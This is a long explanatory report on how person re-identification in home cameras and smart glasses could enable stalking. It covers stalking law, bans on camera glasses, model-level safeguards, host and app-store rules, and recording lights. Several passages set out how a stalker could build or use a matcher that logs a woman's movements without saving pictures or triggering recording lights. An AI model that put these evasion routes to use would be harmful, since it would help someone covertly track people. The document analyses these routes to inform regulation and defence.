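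The English Act's examples of acts associated with stalking include following someone, loitering, and "watching or spying on a person". Using a camera that alerts a man whenever a particular woman passes fits the last example well. If he left the alert running for a month, a court would probably reject the argument that there was no conduct on two occasions because he set it only once and the software did the rest. Each time he opened a notification would also count against him.

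Harassment is the harder element to prove. In *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), the UK Supreme Court described it as conduct calculated to cause alarm, fear or distress that does cause it. Until the woman learns of the tracking, it has caused her none of these. A prosecutor could reply that the Act says only that harassment "includes" alarming or distressing someone, but the offence is probably incomplete until she finds out. Once she does, she may well be distressed about the whole month, and the prosecution can argue that his conduct caused this distress, even though it came later.

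Charging him with an attempt wouldn't solve the problem. In English law, a person can't be guilty of attempting an offence that only magistrates can try, and the section 2A offence is one of these. To be guilty of attempting the section 4A offence, he would have to intend to cause her fear or distress, and a man who hides his camera can say he never meant her to find out.

US federal law can apply earlier, because it is enough that his conduct "would be reasonably expected to cause" substantial emotional distress. Secretly logging a former wife's movements plausibly meets that test on the first day. But prosecutors must also prove that he intended to harm, harass or intimidate her, so watching her out of obsession may not be enough without threats or other evidence of that intent.

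On-device processing can also make federal jurisdiction harder to establish. If a man lives two streets from his victim and crosses no border, prosecutors would need to show that he used the internet or a similar facility. An alert sent to his phone through a push-notification service probably qualifies. That use would be much harder to show if a hub does the matching offline and displays the result on its own screen.

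Prosecutors bring most US stalking cases under state laws, which differ on whether monitoring someone without threatening them can be an offence. Illinois law covers anyone who knowingly monitors a particular person, by any device, if they should know that this would frighten or distress a reasonable person, whether or not the person monitored reacts that way. California's offence requires a credible threat as well as following or harassment, so silent matching alone would not qualify.

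### Orders that apply before any harm

Protective orders may be more useful than prosecution for stopping someone early. Under the Stalking Protection Act 2019, police in England and Wales can ask a magistrates' court for an order against a person who has carried out acts associated with stalking and poses a risk to someone else. The court must have reasonable cause to believe the order is necessary to protect the person at risk. The police do not have to prove that the person was distressed, and the risk can come from acts that would look harmless in other circumstances. The order lasts at least two years, and breaching it carries up to five years in prison.

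With such an order, a court could forbid the man to point a camera at the street or use software that recognizes people, and could require him to hand over his devices. A former wife could also apply to the family court herself for a non-molestation order.

Many protective orders, including those that US state courts issue, tell a person to stay a certain distance from the victim and not to contact her. A man whose hallway camera recognizes the victim when she comes to collect the children may not be breaking either condition. An order that explicitly covered cameras and recognition software would make this a breach, without any need to prove how she felt.

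Police still need a reason to apply for an order against a suspected stalker, and someone has to find out whether he obeys it. If the woman he is following doesn't suspect a camera, the reason will usually be something else he did, such as sending her messages or waiting outside her office.

### What a prosecutor would need from the device

A gallery with dated sightings and an alert set for one person would show that the watching was repeated and aimed at her. It wouldn't necessarily show who was responsible, since several people in a household may share a hub. Account records on the phone and signs that the suspect opened the alerts could help establish that. Messages in which she told him to leave her alone would be evidence that he ought to have known the watching was harassment.

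His phone's location history could be the most damaging evidence. If it showed that on several days he left the house within a few minutes of an alert and went where she was going, the case would no longer depend on silent watching, because he would also have been following her or loitering.

The device can't show how the watching affected her, so in England and Wales the prosecution would normally need her testimony. If the police find the gallery before she knows about it, telling her causes the distress that completes the offence, though they would presumably have to tell her anyway for her safety.

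### Bans on glasses and what they cover

Limits on camera glasses can work before anyone has become a victim. Some restrict the device and others restrict recording. Limits on recording may not cover re-ID, because a matcher can compute an embedding and discard the picture. No measure described here appears to have been written with matching in mind.

From December 7, 2026, the UK Parliament will ban any wearable device with a camera from its Westminster estate. The ban covers pin badges and some ear pods but not phones or current smartwatches, according to The Express Tribune's *Britain bans smart glasses from parliament* (2026). It will prevent wearers from matching people as well as filming them, though a phone in a breast pocket with its lens showing could still do both. Courts in England and Wales have also prohibited Meta's glasses, under existing restrictions on taking pictures in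 court.

Private venues have acted faster than the government. By August, some British pubs, restaurants, theatres and private clubs had banned Meta's glasses, according to TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons*, and cinema operators have been introducing limits too. These bans depend on staff noticing the glasses, which look much like ordinary ones.

Several Australian city councils have banned smart glasses from public places they own, such as swimming pools and playgrounds, according to Tom Sulston of the campaign group Digital Rights Watch in CIVICUS Lens' interview *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (2026). The retailer Kmart stopped selling its own cheap version after public pressure. The attorney-general has told the Privacy Commissioner to investigate the devices, and some companies have not answered the commissioner's inquiries. The federal government has proposed limits on the glasses in its own workplaces,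 according to EconoTimes' *UK Weighs Smart-Glasses Restrictions After MPs Raise Privacy Concerns* (2026).

Norway's government announced on October 5 that it wanted a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places while an expert group advises on permanent rules, according to *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller* (2026), a press release from the digitalization ministry, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet. Business Standard's *Norway proposes temporary ban on AI glasses in public spaces* (2026) lists schools, healthcare facilities, parks and beaches. Private use and filming with consent would remain legal, according to The Express Tribune's *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places* (2026). If the final rules depend on consent to filming, a wearer who saves no video could argue that he doesn't need consent.

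Elsewhere in Europe, most action concerns filming or the companies that sell the glasses. The French investigation is about videos of women that men posted online. In Germany, HateAid has filed a complaint against Meta, which holds about 76% of the world market for smart glasses, according to CIVICUS Lens. Dutch consumer and digital rights groups asked a court in late November to halt sales. A halt would cover everything the glasses can do, but would presumably not affect pairs people already own. The European Data Protection Board has recommended safeguards for recording.

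In the United States, the school bans that states have considered, including Utah's, restrict the glasses themselves. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed concerned secret recording. State eavesdropping laws, some of which require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording, cover sound, so they don't apply to a matcher that uses only pictures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it restricts | Matching without recording |
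|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | Starts December 7 | Wearable cameras | Covered |
| English and Welsh courts | In force | Meta's glasses, because of limits on pictures | Covered in practice |
| British private venues | In force in some venues | Mostly the glasses | Covered if staff notice them |
| Australian council pools and playgrounds | In force in several cities | Smart glasses | Covered |
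| Norwegian temporary ban | Proposed | AI glasses in selected places | Depends on the final wording |
| French investigation | Under way | Covert videos posted online | Not covered |
| Dutch court case | Pending | Sale of the glasses | Covered for future buyers |
| US school bans | Enacted in Utah, proposed elsewhere | Smart glasses in schools | Covered |
| California bill | Vetoed | Secret recording | Not covered |

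The device bans would make it harder for a stranger to collect embeddings of people at a pool or in a theatre. They would do much less to stop a stalker from learning a woman's routine, which is the part of stalking that re-ID would change most. Her routine is easiest to learn on her street and outside her workplace, where few of the bans apply. The bans also don't cover fixed cameras, so none would restrict the former husband's doorbell camera.

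### The Commons debate and the accessibility objection

Anna Sabine, who opened the Commons debate on November 4, objected to place bans on different grounds, arguing that banning the glasses at swimming pools, as in Australia, tells women that they are safe only in certain places, according to Hansard. She also warned that "ghost Meta" shops now offer to remove the light that shows when the glasses are filming. Tech Times UK's *'Ban Convicted Sex Offenders From Buying Smart Glasses'* (2026) reported in September that Meta had already updated its software to try to stop people from bypassing the light. A working light would warn people of matching only if it came on whenever the camera was in use, even when the glasses saved nothing.

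Satvir Kaur, the minister who replied, said the government was considering rules on who could obtain the glasses and where people could use them. She announced no ban and gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes. She noted that filming was already illegal in some settings, such as courts, and that NHS England and the Department for Education were reviewing wearable technology. Later that month, the Department for Education announced plans to change its guidance to ban the glasses in schools, according to RTL Today's *UK parliament bans smart glasses on its grounds* (2026).

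Existing law on covert filming leaves a gap, as MPs pointed out in March. According to Westminster Brief's *Non-consensual Filming*, one MP told the minister Jess Phillips that such videos fall in a "legal grey area between voyeurism and harassment". Phillips replied that harassment in public should fall under the law on sex-based harassment. That law requires an intention to cause harassment, alarm or distress, so it is poorly suited to cases where a man films his victim and doesn't want her to notice.

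The main objection to restricting the glasses is that they help blind and partially sighted people, a benefit that Kaur raised in her reply and Sabine accepted in her speech. Sabine had met the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB) a few weeks earlier. By her account, the charity said the technology could be hugely beneficial but did not want to be "a fig leaf for Meta to justify poor practice", and its members had the same concerns as everyone else. Sabine herself thought Meta had not designed the glasses with blind people in mind. The RNIB's position, as she described it, doesn't amount to support for a ban.

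Most of the proposals now include an exemption. Parliament may allow the devices on medical, accessibility or disability grounds. Norway's digitalization minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, is open to exempting blind people, as the country's association of the blind had requested, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller*.

Sabine's party, the Liberal Democrats, has proposed applying the exemption at the point of sale. Self (2026) reported in *Lib Dems* on November 30 that buyers would need a certificate of vision impairment or an assessment from a National Health Service low-vision professional. This goes much further than the party's September proposal to bar convicted sex offenders from buying the glasses. The charity Rape Crisis called that proposal well-intentioned but questioned how anyone would enforce it, and wanted the glasses off the market.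 A ban on sales to sex offenders would also miss most people who stalk a former partner, since many presumably have no such conviction. The newer plan would cover these stalkers, but not glasses already sold or passed on second-hand.

The accessibility objection is stronger against a ban on camera glasses than against a ban on recording. A blind wearer who wants to know what a sign says needs the camera to analyze a picture but not to keep it. A ban on recording would still allow that use, but it would also allow matching. A ban on the glasses would stop both, so it needs an accessibility exemption.

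A ban on matching itself would still allow sign-reading, but it would stop glasses from telling blind users which friend has just come into the room, which they may want to know. Meta has used that example to defend face recognition in its glasses. A rule could in principle allow matching for friends who have agreed to it and forbid it for people who have not, such as a woman walking past a gate, but the glasses would need a way to determine who had agreed.

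## Taking the ability out of the model

A regulator could allow camera glasses but require that the models in them be unable to match people. It would have to say which models have this ability, and developers would have to remove it without ruining the models for other uses.

### Object search with no people in the training data

Police want software that can find a particular car or bag across hours of video. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether training such software only on objects prevents it from tracking people.

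The researchers used YouTube-VIS, a public collection of video clips with objects marked in 40 categories, to make two training sets of about 93,000 pictures each. One set contained 3,308 objects, including 1,792 people, and the other contained 3,304 objects and no people. They trained the same networks on each set to place pictures of one object close together and pictures of different objects far apart. Then they had the networks search for people. They cut every figure out of its background so that a network could not match people by where they stood.

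The main network was CLIP, a general-purpose model that had already learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. These are its mAP scores on people:

| Test set | CLIP before this training | Trained on objects, no people | Trained on objects and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VIS | 68.3 | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| OVIS, where objects often hide one another | 44.6 | 66.9 | 68.4 |
| CUHK03 | 22.9 | 33.8 | 34.7 |
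| Market-1501 | 14.7 | 23.5 | 26.3 |

Removing every person from the training set lowered CLIP's score by less than two points on YouTube-VIS and by less than three on every other test. Three other networks lost between 2.5 and 3.4 points on YouTube-VIS. Training CLIP to tell objects apart also made it much better at telling people apart. Scores are far lower on CUHK03 and Market-1501, which show small figures from different cameras, than on YouTube-VIS, where all the pictures of a person come from one clip.

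CLIP's 400 million training pictures must have included many people, so the network in the middle column had already seen some. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained CLIP from scratch. Without people in the training set, it scored 78.4 on YouTube-VIS and 17.7 on Market-1501, compared with 79.7 and 18.4 with them. This is the cleanest evidence in the study, and the gap is just as small.

The baseline is less certain. Balasubramanian reported 0.4 on Market-1501 for the same version of CLIP with no further training, against 14.7 here. Ranking the pictures at random would score about 0.2. Removing the background probably helps, but a gap this large suggests that the two set-ups also differ in some other way. The comparison between the two training sets doesn't depend on which baseline is right.

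A network built for re-ID still does better. CLIP-ReID, which starts from the same CLIP network and trains on pictures of people from MSMT17, scored 39.8 on CUHK03 and 50.6 on Market-1501 in Balasubramanian's tests. The version of CLIP trained only on objects scored 32.8 on the same kind of CUHK03 pictures. Differences in set-up make this a rough comparison, but on CUHK03, one of the two datasets, the object-trained network comes fairly close to CLIP-ReID.

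### Why learning about things is enough

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, introduced the term "overlearning" for a model that learns sensitive abilities its training task did not require. They trained a small network on photographs of 500 people to tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's, which it did with 98.8% accuracy. They then trained a second network to identify the person from the numbers in the first one's last layer. It was right 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

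They also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. A second network could still infer the race of new faces from the numbers those classifiers computed for them about 61% to 62% of the time, compared with 42.5% for guessing. The result was almost exactly the same when the training faces were of mixed race.

Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained for different tasks on the same faces and found that the early layers became very similar early in training. They suspect that varied training data pushes a network toward general features. A gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people.

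Object search is an even more direct route to re-ID because it already requires telling individual objects apart. To distinguish two parked cars of the same model, a network has to detect differences in color, texture, shape and small marks, and people's coats, bags and hair differ in the same ways. On CUHK03, Nguyen and colleagues' object-trained network scored 25.6 using only people's upper clothing and 18.5 using only their bags.

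The skill also transfers from people to other objects. On the benchmark in *VisDrone-ReID* (2026), which contains drone pictures of several kinds of object, OSNet trained only on the people in Market-1501 ranked the right match first in 75.4% of searches. Some of those objects may be pedestrians, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment without people.

### Which models a rule would cover

A rule that defined re-ID models by their training pictures would not cover the object-search network, which was trained without pictures of people. A rule based on their method would cover too much. *BagDINO* (2026), for example, uses the standard recipe for matching people to match suitcases, with pictures of bags as training data. *Zero-Shot Object Re-Identification in Egocentric Kitchen Videos via Multi-Stage SAM3 Feature Fusion* (2026) uses general-purpose networks, with no extra training, to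 recognize kitchen objects in video from wearable cameras. Glasses that help someone find a mug could run the same networks.

The regulator could instead restrict any model that scores above some limit on a test of re-identifying people. The limit would be hard to set, because CLIP's score on Market-1501 is either 0.4 or 14.7 depending on who ran the test. A general model can also score below the limit and then exceed it after further training. CLIP scored 0.1 on MSMT17 in Balasubramanian's tests, and CLIP-ReID, the same network after training on that dataset, scored 66.2.

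Newer methods make that step smaller. *Generalizable Object Re-Identification via Visual In-Context Prompting* (2025) found that DINOv2, another general-purpose network, lacks the fine detail that re-ID needs, and supplied it by adding small learned inputs to each layer. *FM-ReID* (2026) builds re-ID on DINOv2's successor without pre-training it on people. A limit low enough to cover networks that a developer could convert with modest effort would therefore restrict general image networks that have many ordinary uses.

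Song and Shmatikov concluded that nobody can list everything a model has learned, and advised regulators to focus on how people apply models. When a matcher runs on a private device, a regulator can apply that advice only to the supplier, by asking what the product is for and testing whether it does more. Nguyen and colleagues propose including such tests in the approval of AI products and in checks after they go on sale. A maker of luggage-search software would then have to show that the software can't also search for passengers.

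### Two safeguards for object search

Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways to pass such a test. One, index exclusion, works on the gallery. Before the software stores anything, a detector labels each object in the picture. The software then leaves out the embedding of anything labeled "person", so a search can't return it.

Confusion loss works on the network. During training it adds a penalty whenever two pictures of people receive similar embeddings, even if both show the same person:

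L = (1/γ) × log(1 + Σ exp(γ(s − m)))

The sum covers every pair of pictures of people in a training batch whose cosine similarity s is above a margin m. The constant γ sets how much the most similar pairs dominate. In the earlier example, the embeddings of the woman on Monday and on Thursday had a similarity of 0.96. If m is 0.5, γ is 10 and hers is the only such pair, the penalty is about 0.46. Training reduces the penalty by pushing the two embeddings apart, and the pair stops adding to it once their similarity falls to 0.5. The embeddings of her pictures end up scattered among those of other people, so a search for her mostly returns strangers.

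| Safeguard | YouTube-VIS: people | YouTube-VIS: other objects | OVIS: people | OVIS: other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 89.9 | 66.9 | 63.5 |
| Index exclusion | 4.4 | 89.0 | 0.8 | 63.0 |
| Confusion loss | 10.6 | 82.8 | 7.7 | 51.9 |
| Both | 1.7 | 82.0 | 0.1 | 51.5 |

Index exclusion removes most of the ability with almost no loss in object search. It fails when the detector mistakes a person for something else, because that person stays in the gallery. Detectors make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, so those groups could face most of the remaining risk. Nguyen and colleagues found no data on how large this effect is in realistic surveillance video.

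Confusion loss covers some of those mistakes but lowers performance on OVIS by about 12 points. The network can learn to confuse people only if the training set includes pictures of them, so a developer who removed all people from the data to protect privacy couldn't use this method. Longer training made people easier to match again, so the researchers stopped after one pass through the data. They also restored part of the matching ability despite the confusion loss.

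Both safeguards suit products that have no reason to match people, such as luggage search, but not home cameras that match people to merge repeat alerts.

### Making a model unable to match chosen people

A camera that must match most people could still be unable to match a few. In *Person De-reidentification*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2025, Peng, Tang and colleagues retrain a finished re-ID network on two groups of pictures. One group shows the people to protect, labeled by identity, and the other shows other people, without labels.

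The method makes a copy of every picture with different brightness and color. For the people it doesn't protect, training pulls the embeddings of each picture and its copy together, so the network learns to ignore the change. For protected people, training pushes the two apart, so their embeddings depend on lighting and background. A protected woman filmed by two cameras then looks like two people to the network. An extra rule places strangers' pictures closer to a picture of her than her own other pictures are, and another preserves the similarities among everyone else. Without that last rule, the network lost its ability to match anybody.

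The researchers tested it on pictures of the protected people from cameras that had played no part in the retraining:

| Dataset | People protected | Rank-1, protected people | Rank-1, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | 25 | 80.3 → 4.6 | 85.4 → 77.0 |
| MSMT17 | 100 | 79.5 → 13.1 | 85.4 → 67.1 |
| Market-1501 | 25 | 89.3 → 10.7 | 96.3 → 91.1 |
| Market-1501 | 50 | 94.0 → 12.0 | 96.3 → 84.4 |

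The protection is strong, but as the list grows, it weakens and the network becomes less accurate at re-identifying everyone else. With 100 people on the list, the network's accuracy on MSMT17 fell by 18 points. A list of everyone in one city who might want protection would be far longer.

These figures also come from searches among thousands of people. On MSMT17, the gallery for the 100-person test held pictures of 3,060 people. A network that can't pick a woman out of 3,060 people may still pick her out of the 20 who regularly pass one gate, but the study doesn't test a group that small.

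Whoever retrains the model also has to know whom to protect. In the test with 100 people, the retraining used about 43 labeled pictures of each. Peng and colleagues have in mind residents, employees and homeowners who want cameras to track outsiders but not themselves, and a camera's owner can easily supply pictures of them. But the woman on the sidewalk remains exposed, because she is one of the outsiders the system is meant to keep tracking.

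To protect her, a company would need pictures of her and a way to send the retrained network to the man's camera. A former wife could supply the pictures if she knew which brand of camera he used. If many women did so, the company's collection of photographs of people with reason to hide would be a valuable target for thieves. The company would also have to retrain the network and update its cameras whenever someone new sent pictures.

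Faces are harder to make unmatchable. Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, tried to make a face network forget ten people. One standard method, which retrains the network on their pictures with random labels, reduced its accuracy at classifying them to zero, but the network still ranked the right person first in 98.2% of searches, the same as before. Zakharov's own method, which pushes apart pictures of the same person, cut mAP from 88.7 to 16.0, but the right person still came first in 65.9% of searches. Adding 75,000 pictures of other people to the gallery lowered that to 56.3%. Zakharov attributes part of the remaining accuracy to near-identical photographs in the test set. Even so, a stalker could often learn whether a woman had come by.

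Deleting a person's pictures from the training data protects her even less. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, retrained a network without one person's pictures, and it still ranked another picture of that person first 96.8% of the time. Their own method lets a company switch off what the network learned from people who asked for deletion, but the network can still match those people afterward, as it can any stranger.

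### Why the safeguards bind only a willing supplier

A company that sells a camera can build these safeguards into the product, and a regulator can require it to, but someone who assembles a matcher from public parts can avoid them. Index exclusion is a step in the program around the network, so the program's author can leave it out. The other methods change the network itself, but the unchanged versions remain free to download.

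Safeguards inside a network may not survive further training either. Song and Shmatikov retrained networks built for harmless tasks to detect sensitive traits, using an extra dataset 2% to 10% the size of the original. In most tests, the retrained networks outperformed new ones trained on the extra data alone. When a gender classifier was retrained to recognize individuals, the advantage was 7 to 15 percentage points. Suppressing the sensitive information in the early layers blocked this, but at the strongest setting it reduced accuracy on the original task by up to 45 points.

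A network can also be adapted without anyone observing it. In *Privacy-Preserving Adaptive Re-Identification Without Image Transfer*, Rami, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) describe a way for re-ID cameras to adjust to a new location without any images leaving them. They designed it to meet European rules on minimizing personal data, but it also means that the network's improvement need not be visible on any server.

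### What model hosts and licenses forbid

Most people get open models from a few websites, so a host's rules could make re-ID software harder to find. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid content that harasses people or violates a third party's privacy, for example by posting personal information without consent. They don't mention surveillance, face recognition or re-ID. GitHub's *Doxxing and Invasion of Privacy* bars users from posting other people's biometric data, which would cover an uploaded gallery of faceprints but not the network that made them.

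Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, bans content that reveals private information about others without permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* explains that the site also reserves the right to act against other content, guided by the principle of consent. The site could plausibly use that power against a model advertised for following a former partner, but using it against an ordinary re-ID network described as a research tool would be hard to justify.

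GitLab's *Acceptable Use Policy* comes closest to describing the problem, because it restricts "tracking, locating, or monitoring an individual". But the restriction appears to cover customers' use of GitLab's own AI features, not the models they store on GitLab.

Hosts do write rules for particular kinds of tool. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub said it would separate harmful misuse from legitimate general use. A similar rule could cover software described or designed as a way to track one person secretly, but developers could avoid it by describing the same code as a tool for merging alerts.

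Sexual deepfakes give some idea of how such rules work in practice. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Its users organized to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found the copies on Hugging Face. A year later, researchers at AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools there, and seven made fake nudes without the researchers trying to get around safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

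Enforcement can also be uneven. Hugging Face took down models that made Xi Jinping sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Re-ID networks would be harder for moderators to assess than deepfake models, because moderators would have only the description to judge by.

Unlike a host's terms, a license can forbid particular uses wherever the model ends up. Developers of large general-purpose models already do this. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers it examined published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

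If someone ran a re-ID network on a private device, the publisher would have no way to notice a breach of the license. The woman at the gate might notice one, but she isn't a party to the license. A license would matter more to a camera company, which has lawyers and a product that the publisher can inspect. It could keep a free network out of commercial cameras without stopping the man with his script.

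## Limits built into devices and app stores

Websites that host models lose control of them once someone has downloaded them. Companies that sell smart glasses or run app stores keep more control, because they can update a product, remove an app or switch off a camera after the sale. But they built most of these controls to stop secret filming and the naming of strangers, and re-identification software may track people without doing either.

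Suppose a man notices a woman in a green coat at a café and wants his camera glasses to alert him whenever she is near again. An app on his phone would take frames from the glasses, compute an embedding of each person in view, compare it with hers, and delete the frames.

### When the recording light comes on

Meta's glasses have a white light on the front of the frame that blinks briefly for a photo and throughout a video, with no off switch, according to HotHardware's *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings*. Meta enlarged the light from 0.9 to 2 millimeters on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta glasses. It also made them unable to take pictures while something covers the light, according to its *Bystander Privacy* (2025).

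Some wearers found other ways around the light, and Meta has since tried to block them. A July 2026 update disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light, according to The Star's *Meta updates Ray-Ban smart glasses to prevent hidden recording* (2026). Outlook Business reported that a later update stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through. *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by September 1, Meta had disabled photos and video for thousands of users whose lights showed signs of tampering.

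Google's first glasses running its Android XR operating system go on sale on December 10. Shahram Izadi, who leads Google's work on such devices, announced their safeguards in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (2026). Sensors are meant to detect a covered or altered light and block the camera. Pogorelec's *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (2026) calls this a design intention and advises buyers to test it. According to iMagazine's *Okulary z Android XR na smyczy Google* (2026), the light also checks itself while the glasses charge, and the system cuts off the camera if the light has failed.

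Tamper detection only helps when the light is supposed to come on, and most of these glasses are designed to leave it off during some uses of the camera.

| Use of the camera | Ray-Ban Meta (2023) | Newer Meta glasses | Google's glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a photo or video | On | On | On |
| Asking the company's AI about the scene | On | Off | Off |
| Another company's app analyzing frames and discarding them | On | Unclear | Unclear |

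Meta limits the light on its glasses to photos, videos and streaming, arguing that people stop noticing a light that blinks all the time and that bystanders care most about pictures someone keeps. For AI features, it promises to protect bystanders in other ways, "like removing key identifiable information". Because of how Meta built the 2023 glasses, their light still comes on for every use of the camera, so they give bystanders more warning than the newer models.

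Google's rule for the light is nearly the same. Juston Payne, who leads product management for the glasses, said in July that the light should come on when someone can review the captured material later, according to eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026). iMagazine confirms that the light stays off when the wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about the scene. Google says this is because it deletes the frame right after processing. But Shaik (2026) reported in July that the light on Samsung's version comes on whenever the camera is active. The November accounts are more specific and follow Google's announcement, so they are probably right.

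It is less clear whether the light for bystanders comes on when other companies' apps use the camera. Google tells developers that all the glasses have one light for the wearer and one for bystanders, and that apps can't change either. Google's *Plan to support different types of audio glasses and display glasses* mentions that an app's use of the camera can trigger the wearer's light, but not whether it triggers the bystanders' light. Meta's light comes on for streaming, which might include video that the glasses send to another company's app, but Meta's paper doesn't discuss such apps.

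The man's matcher falls into this gap. Meta and Google both look at whether the wearer keeps a picture, but he keeps only an embedding and a list of times. Payne's test could cover the matcher, since the man can review the list later, but Google has described the test only for photos and videos.

A light that came on whenever the camera was in use would be simpler and would cover matching. Google came close to requiring this for Glass, its 2013 smart glasses. Tom's Hardware's *Google Banning Facial Recognition Apps on Glass* reports that developers could not turn off the display while the camera was in use, so that people nearby could see it glowing. Meta's objection still applies, though, because a light that is nearly always on would soon mean nothing.

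Cameras are also likely to run more often without a light. *Google's next Gemini trick could change how you use Android XR glasses* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports signs in the Google app that Gemini may be able to turn on the glasses' camera by itself to answer a question. Meta is reportedly testing a "super sensing" prototype that could raise further concerns about covert recording (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). As cameras run more often for legitimate reasons, a matcher running at the same time becomes harder to notice.

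### What bystanders can do about the light

There is little research on whether people notice the light. eWeek describes a 2025 study of privacy indicators in which participants rated purely visual signals low in usefulness for bystanders who are distracted or have poor vision, and generally preferred designs that also use another sense. The study had eight people in a focus group and seven in a separate evaluation, and it asked for opinions instead of testing people on the street, so it can suggest a problem but can't show how many passers-by would miss a light. Bright sunlight and distance presumably make the light harder to see.

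A bystander also has to know what the light means, and Meta has started an awareness campaign to explain it. Privacy experts told CNN, in a story KSL republished as *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, that people unfamiliar with the technology may not understand the light and that a blind person can't see it. Izadi replied that glasses like Google's could tell a blind wearer when someone nearby is recording, which would help only those who own a pair.

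Payne doubts that a warning is enough. He told CNN that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because the person who gets it doesn't know what to do next. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out that a bystander may not feel safe confronting a stranger. Google is studying phone alerts about nearby glasses, but these could easily become spam. It is also studying limits on the camera in certain places, which Payne said wearers might get around by putting their phone in airplane mode.

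A light would show the woman in the green coat that a stranger's camera was on. She could then turn away or leave, but she couldn't tell whether he was filming her or checking whether he had seen her before. She would learn even less from a light on a doorbell camera, because it would come on for every passer-by.

Sellers offer to disable the recording light on Meta's glasses. Meta removes ads for such services from its platforms, bans the accounts behind them and takes legal action against sellers, according to HotHardware. Google has barred products that hide or disable recording lights from its shopping and advertising services.

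Meta estimates that wearers have tampered with fewer than one in a thousand of the glasses it has sold. Its partner EssilorLuxottica sold 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, so the estimate would mean fewer than 7,000 altered pairs from that year's sales. The figure is encouraging, but it can't measure how many people use re-ID, because a wearer whose matcher runs while the recording light is off has no reason to tamper with the light.

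### What blurring a face removes

When someone wearing Google's glasses asks Gemini about something in view, an app on the wearer's phone is supposed to blur bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. According to KSL, this applies only to questions for Gemini. Photos and videos that the wearer saves still show faces, and the frames that other apps receive presumably do too.

Redaction stops anyone from using Gemini to recognize a face, but it leaves the coat, hair, bag and build visible. In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) tested how much accuracy re-ID networks lose without faces. They blurred the faces in five datasets, including Market-1501, and ran a range of existing networks on the results. Blurring lowered mAP very slightly, and networks trained on the blurred pictures recovered the loss.

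Dietlmeier and colleagues presented this finding as good news for privacy, since researchers could release datasets with blurred faces without making them less useful. It also means that blurring a passerby's face would not keep a matcher from recognizing them.

A later study, *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024), also reports only a marginal drop in performance after blurring faces. In searches where the face was clearly visible in the query and in at least a tenth of the correct gallery pictures, re-ID on the whole person still beat face recognition, and combining the two gave slightly worse results than re-ID alone.

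These tests probably understate how much face redaction would hinder re-identification on glasses. They use surveillance pictures, in which faces tend to be small or partly covered, whereas someone wearing glasses often stands a meter or two from the person in view. Faces also matter more once people change clothes, and models such as SapiensID use faces when they are visible. Redaction should therefore make it harder to recognize someone a month later in different clothes, but do little to prevent a match later the same day.

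The man may not need an app. He could ask Gemini each morning whether a woman in a long green coat with a red bag is in view, and blurring her face would not affect the answer. Gemini runs on Google's servers, so Google could in principle notice the pattern in his questions. But Google deletes the frames, which protects the people in them and leaves it without pictures to check if someone complains later.

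Google could instead cover each person's whole figure with a solid shape. This would hide the coat and hair along with the face, leaving little more than an outline, and Gemini could still read a menu or a street sign. It would be a version of the index exclusion that Nguyen and colleagues tried for object search, and it would also fail for anyone the detector misses. Gemini could no longer answer some questions about people, such as whether the person waving is wearing a uniform, and blind wearers might miss those answers most.

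### Rules for app developers

Google and Meta also restrict how other companies' apps use the cameras. Their rules differ mainly in how they define identifying someone.

Google's 2013 policy for Glass barred apps that used the device's sensors to "cross-reference and immediately present personal information" identifying anyone except the wearer. Google gave facial recognition and voice prints as examples, and said it would not approve any face-recognition apps at that time. An app that looked up strangers' names clearly broke this rule. It is less clear whether "you saw this woman on Monday" is personal information identifying her. If an app silently logged her visits and showed the wearer a timetable in the evening, its developer could also have argued that it presented nothing "immediately".

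The rule for this year's glasses is narrower. According to Pogorelec, the Google Play app store bans apps that use the glasses' camera for real-time facial identification. iMagazine describes a ban on recognizing faces in real time, which sounds wider because an app can recognize a face without identifying the person. Neither version covers recognizing people by their clothes. The "real-time" limit might also exclude apps that compare faces later, using pictures saved to the phone, although the light would have come on for each picture.

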